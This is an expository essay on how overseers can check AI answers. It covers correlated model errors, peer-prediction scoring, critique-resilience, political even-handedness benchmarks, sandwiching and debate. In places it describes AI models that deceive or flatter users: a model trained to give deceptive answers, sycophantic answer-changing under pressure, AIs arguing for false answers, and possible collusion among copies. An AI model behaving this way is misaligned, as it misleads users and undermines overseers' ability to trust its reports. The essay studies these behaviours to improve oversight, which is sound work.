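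Noise can also hide drift. If the first reading of a belief is too high, the next will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have lowered its belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using an earlier reading to predict the change. It also checks how much beliefs move in total. For a rational judge, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where a belief of p has uncertainty p(1 − p). In the example with the expert, the expected squared change is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Uncertainty falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.18, also a change of 0.06. A judge whose belief swings back and forth without becoming surer moves too much, even if the swings cancel out.

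### Passing every test and being wrong

Suppose a medical AI has learned from fabricated trials that a worthless drug works. It assigns a probability of 90% to each of ten claims about the drug's benefits and 10% to their opposites, and it multiplies probabilities correctly when someone combines the claims. Its answers stay the same when a user rewords a question or complains. It would lower its probabilities if it saw evidence of the fraud, but nobody has any. All ten claims are false, so its Brier score on them is 0.9² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

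A judge's inconsistency puts an upper limit on its accuracy. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions when the overseer rewords them. If each question has a right answer, the model gets exactly one of the two versions right whenever it contradicts itself, so its accuracy over both versions is at most 80% + 10% = 90%, and at least 10%. A model that never contradicts itself could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

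Training a model to pass these tests may make the tests less informative. A model can be perfectly stable by never changing its judgments, which keeps the slope and the total movement at zero.

### The arithmetic of agreement

A second judge can provide evidence that a single judge's consistency can't. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. They are both right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 64 / 68, or about 94%, of the time. If they instead share every error, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

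Most pairs of judges fall in between. The table uses the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide.

| Correlation between errors | How often the judges agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the judges agree more often, each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. On a contested question, the overseer sees only how often the judges agree, which isn't enough to tell which row applies. Two judges who agree 84% of the time might each be right 80% of the time and share many errors, as in the third row. Or they might be independent and each be right 91% of the time, in which case their agreed answers would be right 99% of the time.

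Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studies rough numerical estimates, draws on a standard formula for how many independent estimates a group is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

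### How often AI models share mistakes

AI models share a lot of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

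Models from the same company or with the same underlying design overlapped more in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of that overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because good models that agree on a right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong. It could also come from tempting wrong options that would mislead anyone. But an overseer who picks the two best models for independent opinions may get less independence than by picking weaker ones.

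Nearly all models make some of the same mistakes. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all answered the same 160 questions incorrectly in a set of about 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine.

Newer models still share mistakes on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not reliably identify it.

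Asking one model the same question many times is even less informative than asking several models, because a model tends to repeat its own errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining different models improves accuracy only to the extent that it makes their errors less alike, and that repeated answers from one model can be better calibrated but less accurate than a panel of different models. How often a model repeats an answer may therefore be a good guide to whether to trust it, even if repetition doesn't improve the answers themselves.

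Shared errors also distort the scores that one AI gives another. If a judge would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is different.

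### Answers more popular than people expect

A majority can be wrong even when some people in the group know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg were no more confident than the majority, so weighting votes by confidence didn't help.

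The two groups did differ in what they expected others to say. People who answered "yes" thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while people who answered "no" expected to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues therefore propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Suppose 60% answer "yes" but the average prediction was that 75% would. "No" then has 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method chooses "no".

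Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and smaller for general knowledge, at 14%. In theory, the method always selects the answer best supported by the evidence people have, but that answer can be false if the evidence is misleading. The proof also assumes that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. On a contested question, they may not know this. For example, if 10% of people believe an obscure conspiracy theory and everyone predicts that 5% do, the theory is surprisingly popular, so the method would select it.

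Prelec had used the same comparison in 2004 for a different purpose, to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people give an answer and everyone predicted 20%, those who gave it score ln (0.30 / 0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Those who gave the only other answer score ln (0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. There is also a penalty for inaccurate predictions, which here costs each person about 0.03.

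Honesty is the better strategy because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Someone who enjoyed a film has some reason to believe that it is popular, while people who disliked it will predict that fewer people enjoyed it. The person who enjoyed it can therefore expect "I enjoyed it" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and can expect a better score for giving that answer than for lying.

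Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, nobody can expect to gain by lying. The proof requires a very large group whose members start with the same expectations, update them by Bayes' theorem and try to maximise their scores. Their opinions must also be independent samples from the same population, and people with different opinions must have different expectations about what others think. These are demanding assumptions for a political or moral dispute, in which the two sides may have started with very different expectations. Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is about whether people report what they believe, and honest people can all believe something false.

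### Truth serums for language models

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum to train a language model, treating many responses from the same model as if they came from different people. Given a true-or-false question and a user's stated opinion, each response gave an answer and predicted how the other responses would answer. Training did not use the correct answers. Afterwards, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

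The improvement may not come from the honesty theorem. One variant of the serum also makes honesty an equilibrium but didn't reduce sycophancy, while a simpler method that asks for no predictions did. Both successful methods reward rare answers more, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this explains the improvement. They call it a conjecture because they compared four methods on one set of questions. They also point out that the theory concerns the model's own belief, not the correct answer. Accuracy improved here because the model already knew most of the answers and had been abandoning them to please the user. On a question where training had given it a false belief, the same reward would encourage it to report that belief with more conviction.

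The serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which reward answers for what they reveal about other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to several models at once:

1. Two models answer the same question.
2. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely the second model's answer is.
3. It reads the first model's answer and estimates again.
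4. The first model's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If the estimate rises from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say, while evasive or invented ones don't. The weak model never has to judge whether an answer is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version of this result for large, varied groups whose expectations differ within limits.

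In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. When the researchers asked AI judges to grade answers directly, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the judge's size.

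That is a promising result for people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. But the questions, such as those from school and professional exams, had known answers, and the models date from 2024. Qiu and colleagues' main theorems concern one model lying while the others are honest, so they leave open what happens when several models collude. Copies of a model could cause a similar problem without communicating. If they had all learned the same false answer, each copy's answer would help to predict the others', and all would score well.

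### Answers that survive criticism

An overseer can also accept an answer if determined critics fail to find anything wrong with it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call such an answer *critique-resilient*. A critic has to point to a specific flaw that someone can check by reading a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. A verifier with a fixed budget of time or effort decides whether the flaw is real. The critic can also object that the answer is too obscure to check, or that the question is ambiguous, in which case the organisers drop the question.

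They tested this on mathematics. Eight models wrote 352 questions and made 2,464 attempts to answer each other's. Models argued over the alleged flaws, other models judged the arguments, and people with advanced degrees settled the cases where the AI judges weren't unanimous. This took about 90 hours of human work. The resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on a conventional mathematics competition. Even GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions, agreed closely with the human verdicts on alleged flaws.

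Surviving criticism didn't guarantee that an answer was right. Of 3,779 pairs of answers that nobody had proved wrong, each pair responding to the same question, 160 were contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was false. Contradictions were common when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and almost absent between leading models. The agreement between leading models is encouraging, but this check can't detect errors they share, because models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

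The more wrong answers critics reject, the stronger the evidence that a surviving answer is right. Suppose 60% of an AI's answers are right and the critics never reject a right one. If they reject 80% of the wrong answers, a surviving answer is right 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08), or about 88%, of the time. If they reject only 20%, the figure is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.32), or about 65%, only slightly above the original 60%.

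On many contested questions, an overseer should expect something closer to the second case, because people dispute the flaws as well as the answers. Suppose an AI recommends a climate policy by counting harm to people in the next century as heavily as harm to people alive today. Some critics will call that a serious error, and others the only fair assumption. If the verifier upholds only flaws that everyone recognises, this objection fails, and both the recommendation and its opposite would survive. If one side's objection is enough, neither survives. If the verifier decides for itself, the test would measure the verifier's own opinion. The rule about ambiguous questions wouldn't help much either, since it would remove many of the questions that most need oversight.

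Marro and colleagues warn against extending the method to fields where wrong answers don't contain checkable flaws, and they leave open whether it can be used in ethics and policy. The method can still work on parts of a contested answer. Both sides of the climate dispute would accept that a misquoted study, an arithmetic error or a contradiction between two paragraphs is a flaw. An overseer could have critics search for such flaws, reject or correct the answer if the critics find any, and list the disputed objections separately for the decision-maker.

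## Value questions: what can be checked when several answers are reasonable

Two people can agree on every fact about a climate policy and still disagree about how much people today should sacrifice for future generations. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them could be mistaken. *Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, so a society that abolished slavery corrected a mistake rather than just changing its tastes. *Relativists* believe that moral claims can be true, but only by the standards of a particular person or culture, which would explain why some disputes persist among thoughtful people. *Expressivists* believe that moral claims mainly express attitudes such as disapproval, which would explain why people who sincerely call something wrong usually feel some pull to avoid it. *Error theorists* agree with realists that moral claims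 are attempts to state facts, but think no such facts exist, because they would be unlike anything else in nature.

If moral realism is right, a value question has a correct answer, but nobody can look it up, and a whole panel of experts could get it wrong. If relativism is right, the overseer has to say whose standards apply before scoring an answer. If expressivism is right, there is no moral fact for the answer to match, though the overseer can still check whether the attitudes behind it are consistent and rest on true beliefs. An overseer who accepted error theory wouldn't approve any moral claim as true, but people would still have to choose a policy and would want accurate information. Few overseers will settle this dispute, so they need checks that are useful whichever view is correct.

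### Checks that don't depend on a moral theory

Suppose someone asks an AI whether their country should abolish the death penalty, and the AI says yes, because executions don't deter murder. That reason is a factual claim, so the overseer can check whether the research supports it as strongly as the AI suggested.

The overseer can also check whether the conclusion follows. Here it doesn't, because the AI left out a premise, such as "a punishment is justified only if it prevents crime." Many supporters of the death penalty reject that premise and think murderers deserve to die whether or not it deters anyone. If the AI states the premise, readers can see what they would have to accept, though the dispute remains unsettled. Expressivists have trouble explaining how an argument can be valid if its premises are neither true nor false (the Frege–Geach problem), but most of them try to solve the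 problem instead of giving up on moral arguments.

Another check is whether the AI can state each side's case in terms that side would accept. In an *ideological Turing test* on the death penalty, the AI and several real supporters each write a short case for it. Other supporters then read the cases and guess which ones are genuine. The AI passes if their guesses are no better than chance. Random guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 answers right out of 100, so a small trial can't show much. Readers might also recognise an AI's prose style, so the organisers could have someone rewrite all the cases in one style, or ask readers how well each case represents their view.

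Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants its Claude models to be able to pass this test, but it doesn't report a score. A model that passes can state a view well on request, but it may never mention that view unless asked.

### Mirrored requests from opposite sides

Anthropic measured whether models treat opposite sides equally, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The requested help includes persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence.

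The model answers each request, and a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers. The main measure, *even-handedness*, is whether both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

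Anthropic tested some models with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts.

| Model | System prompt used | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The gap between them and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic had found that system prompts can make a substantial difference.

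A model can be even-handed across a pair of opposing questions even if each answer is one-sided. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46% of its answers. Leaving those views out may be what users want when they ask for a persuasive essay. But someone who asks only one of the two questions gets no benefit from the equally good essay the model would have written for the other side.

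Newer Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user.

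With scores this close to 100%, the test no longer distinguishes well between good models. Developers can also train for it, since Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports writing 3,240 new pairs based on the test's own topic categories and task types, and using them to train models to be more even-handed. That may well make a model fairer, but a higher score afterwards could partly reflect practice with this kind of question. An overseer would learn more from mirrored requests in an unfamiliar form, such as long conversations, which Anthropic's test doesn't cover.

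### When the grader is a model

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both its own answers and other models' answers. It gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than itself, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. But Anthropic had trained Claude on the company's own idea of balance, so Claude may also give higher scores to other models whose answers fit that idea.

Anthropic checked the grades with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The 92% is less impressive because most pairs passed. The average score in the table is roughly 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

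The disagreements also had a pattern. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a sample of 250 prompts on which the graders differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer contained only a remark that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side's case was clearly better argued. Claude gave these pairs failing grades. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how much weight the grader gives to the quality of the arguments.

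Ordinary users can judge political slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. These judgments are good evidence about whether people will accept a model as fair, but weaker evidence about whether it is fair, because people can also see bias in an accurate answer they dislike.

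### OpenAI's five signs of bias

OpenAI grades each answer on its own instead of comparing pairs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, looks for five faults:

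- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Neutral questions produced little bias, but charged ones produced more, especially liberal ones. This could mean that the models lean left, or that the liberal questions were more provocative.

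The five versions differ in subject as well as political slant. On immigration, for example, the mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to these would differ, so it makes sense to grade them separately, but doing so relies more on the grader's own idea of an objective answer. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defined bias and was mostly trying to stop certain conversational habits. Some of those habits are still worth measuring. Amplifying a user's stance, for example, is close to sycophancy, and an overseer can recognise it without knowing which side is right.

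OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If 1% of responses were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer scores.

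### When the evidence is lopsided

Balance can mislead people if the evidence favours one side. Suppose there are 40 good studies of whether a vaccine causes a certain disease, and 38 find no link. One user asks an AI to assess the evidence for a link, and another asks for the evidence against one. An AI that describes two studies to each user, in equal depth, could be rated perfectly even-handed, but the first user would be badly misinformed.

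Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Both approaches require someone to decide whether a consensus exists or a viewpoint is legitimate, and people who disagree with that decision may call it biased.

For factual questions, a better test is whether both users get the same account of the evidence. In the vaccine example, each should learn that 38 studies found no link and two did. Allen and Peterson's experiment with hospital prices tested something similar, since the models' estimates shouldn't have depended on what the user hoped to show. Equal effort is a better standard for a pair of persuasive essays, as long as neither contains false claims. On the death penalty, the overseer could require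 the same facts about deterrence in both essays and equally good arguments about what murderers deserve.

Political answers also need a separate check for accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of fault, so it doesn't contradict the developers' scores, but it shows how much a test of even-handedness alone can miss.

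### Which sides to compare

Whoever writes a mirrored test has to choose which sides to include. Anthropic's test focused mainly on American politics, and OpenAI's on conversations in American English. A test that pairs a liberal request with a conservative one can leave out socialists, libertarians and anyone whose politics follow from their religion. Adding more sides still requires deciding which ones belong, since few people would want a test to reward an equally good case for slavery.

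A paired comparison is easier to defend when there is an independent reason to treat both requests alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, along with control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. An overseer can also write the same request in different languages. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in.

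Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, propose that a fair model should predict every party's writing equally well. All ten models they tested were worse at predicting texts from far-right and nationalist parties than texts from social-democratic ones, and extra training to follow instructions hardly changed this. A model could fail this test and still give both sides equally good help, so overseers who report that a model is "unbiased" should say which test they used.

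### A Christian standard

Some evaluators openly adopt one side's values. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven parts of life, such as health, money and faith. AI judges scored the answers using either a general rubric, meant to suit people of many beliefs, or a Christian one.

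One question came from a person struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer suggested journaling, seeing a therapist and letting go of resentment for one's own sake. It did well on the general rubric. It did badly on the Christian one because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping. The answer that did better on the Christian rubric cited the Bible's call to forgive as God forgives, and suggested prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor or counsellor. Both answers encouraged forgiveness and said it needn't mean reconciliation.

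| Average score out of 100 | General rubric | Christian rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 78 | 61 |
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |

The choice of rubric also changed which model scored highest. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first on the general rubric but tied for eighth on the Christian one, where a Qwen3 model came first.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to a secular outlook that emphasises personal autonomy and emotional well-being. The examples support this, but the 17-point fall is weak evidence of a bias against Christianity in particular. Nobody told the models to answer as Christians, and their scores might also have fallen on a Muslim, Buddhist or utilitarian rubric. The researchers recommend building tests for other traditions. They also recommend repeating the questions with an instruction to take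 a Christian perspective, which would show whether the models lack the knowledge or just don't use it unprompted.

A church choosing an AI for its members could reasonably prefer the Christian rubric, and an atheist looking for advice about a friend could reasonably reject it. Some people who consider themselves Christians could also reject it, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, who don't accept the Nicene Creed on which it is based. Skytland and colleagues don't claim that everyone should adopt their standard, and they argue that the general rubric isn't neutral either. An overseer can accept that argument and still compare the two rubrics by asking which of the people affected by the answers would agree to each one.

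### Neutrality in US government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The guidance to agencies on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Comparing a model's answers cannot establish whether its developer built in such judgments intentionally.

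Under the guidance, agencies may ask sellers for the methods and results of their bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. Agencies may also ask how a model's scores differ between ambiguous and straightforward questions. But the guidance sets no pass mark. If one model scored 97% for even-handedness and another 66%, an agency would have to decide for itself whether either was good enough.

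In June 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause based on the order. According to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*, the draft required models to be unbiased and let the government test them without disclosing how. One trade group called this "infeasible", and another said it lacked clear definitions and benchmarks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, replied that contractors understood perfectly well what it meant, but agreed that enforcement needed more work. EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners warned that an undefined standard of neutrality could make models less accurate and let an administration penalise them for political reasons. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the agency issued a clause in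 October with some changes that industry groups had requested.

The advantage of secret tests is that developers can't train a model on the questions. A government could keep the questions secret and still publish the grading criteria, the pass mark and some sample pairs. Contractors would then know what they had to achieve, and outsiders could object if the tests left out one side of an issue or rewarded false balance.

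## From questions with known answers to questions without them

An even-handed answer can still be false. To find out whether an oversight procedure leads judges to true answers, researchers usually test it on *stand-in questions*, whose answers they know but hide from the judges. They then apply the result to contested questions, where nobody can score the judges. That step relies on an argument with four premises:

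1. The procedure makes judges more accurate on stand-in questions.
2. Those questions resemble contested ones in whatever determines accuracy.
3. The AI behaves alike on both.
4. The answer key is right.

The conclusion is that the procedure makes judges more accurate on contested questions. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 41% (0.8⁴) sure that all four are true. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the experiments would no longer be a good reason to believe it. The conclusion also makes sense only for contested questions that have a right answer, which may exclude some disputes about values.

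Stand-in questions come from four main sources:

| Source | How the experimenter knows the answer |
|---|---|
| Specialist tasks | Specialists can check the answers, but the judges can't |
| Planted errors | The experimenter inserted the error and kept a verified version without it |
| Paired data | The experimenter edited the data to support a different answer, or none |
| Questions settled since | The answer arrived after people had given theirs |

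### Whether judges get better at judging

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using specialist tasks. The method is called *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the specialists. The judges use the AI to find answers without help from the specialists, who assess the results at the end. This puts the judges in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than any specialist.

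In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of specialists. Participants could ask a chatbot about exam questions, or about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, using the best method | 66% | 67% |
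| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing better alone than the AI did. They also showed participants the right answer after each question so they could learn which strategies worked, feedback that overseers of contested questions don't get. Even with the answers shown, when participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

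Accuracy can also rise without anyone checking the AI. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 55%. If an AI gets 60% of the remaining questions right and the person accepts its answers to them, the score rises to 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%. These invented scores are close to the real ones for exam questions, 57% and 75%.

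Recchia and colleagues suspect that this is what happened. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right, and a replication found the same pattern. People may have asked more about harder questions, but the pattern is no evidence that cross-examining the AI was what helped.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of the problem, in which a judge believes whatever the AI says. If the AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time, this judge is also right 90% of the time and may beat every real oversight procedure, even though no oversight is taking place.

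They propose measuring instead how much a procedure favours an AI that argues for the truth. The AI argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. The *agent score difference* is

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations.

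| Judge | p(true) | p(false) | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes whatever the AI says | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Questions a single AI | 80% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Hears a debate between identical AIs | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Finds lies more convincing | 60% | 80% | −0.29 |

A score of zero means the AI gains nothing by arguing for the truth. In a debate where identical AIs speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is being scored, so a judge who gives the true answer a probability of 80% gives the false one 20%.

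Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They reported a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so halving the published scores shows how much more the judge believed a truthful AI than a lying one. The gap was 68 to 71 percentage points with debate, but only 14 to 18 when the judge questioned a single AI. A judge working alone favoured the true answer by 62 points, so on these problems debate was slightly better than judging alone and questioning a single AI was much worse.

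The experiment was small, and its AIs argued for false answers only because the researchers told them to. An AI that wanted to deceive might argue for them more convincingly. Researchers also need to know which side is true to calculate the agent score difference. It strengthens the evidence that a procedure works on stand-in questions, but it doesn't help show that the result carries over to contested ones.

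A judge can also reach a correct verdict and still be misinformed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a procedure may ensure a correct verdict and accurate statements without controlling what else the judge infers from the transcript. For example, after a debate that mentioned only dry years, a judge might correctly conclude that a dam is safe at today's water level and then see no need to reinforce it. Experimenters could test for this by asking judges what they would do next, as well as which answer is right.

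### Whether the questions are alike

Bowkis and colleagues object to the second premise because nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task that nobody can score. There is also reason to expect contested questions to differ from those with answer keys, which someone managed to settle. Contested questions may remain open because the evidence is thin or because people tend to reason badly about them.

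Planted errors avoid part of this problem, because an experimenter can put a misquotation or a faulty calculation into an answer to a contested question. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) used them to test how well the free version of ChatGPT checks chemistry results. One set of results was sound, and five others each had a planted error, such as the wrong scale for the experiment. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, ChatGPT found three of the five errors. It found the other two after the user said, without giving details, that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

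ChatGPT also raised speculative doubts about the sound results. A checker that rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the experiment needs a verified version to show how often the checker raises false alarms. ChatGPT also didn't always fix the errors it found. In the case with the wrong scale, it noticed the problem with the units but kept a conclusion that depended on the error. Lavinda ran only one conversation for each version and scored the responses alone, so the design is more useful than the figures.

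Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors an AI makes by itself. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors. Eighty are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. Twenty are subtle, and reviewers catch 20% of those, which brings the total caught to 76. If the developers then train the AI to stop making the errors the reviewers caught, 8 obvious and 16 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would catch about 43% of these if they looked again, but they would still catch 76% of planted errors that matched the original mixture. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of an AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so an experimenter might not think to plant them. A harder test would use real AI errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later.

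In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed AI checkers on very difficult exam questions with known answers. On these questions, 31% of the answers approved by their main checker, built on OpenAI's o3, were right. They then applied it directly to AI answers to 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. People were able to check 91 of the answers it approved, and 10 (11%) were right.

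The share of approved answers that were right could have fallen from 31% to 11% even if the checker was no worse on the unsolved questions. The exam figures imply that it approved about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, and that about 13% of all the answers were right. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right, an equally good checker would approve right answers amounting to 0.34 × 4% = 1.4% of the total and wrong answers amounting to 0.11 × 96% = 10.6%. About 11% of approved answers would then be right, as Nie and colleagues found. To tell whether the checker had got worse, people would also have to check a sample of the answers it rejected.

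The unsolved questions did expose one definite weakness. Many of the wrong answers the checker had approved cited references that don't exist. Such errors probably matter less on exam questions with short answers, so a test using only those questions could easily miss the problem.

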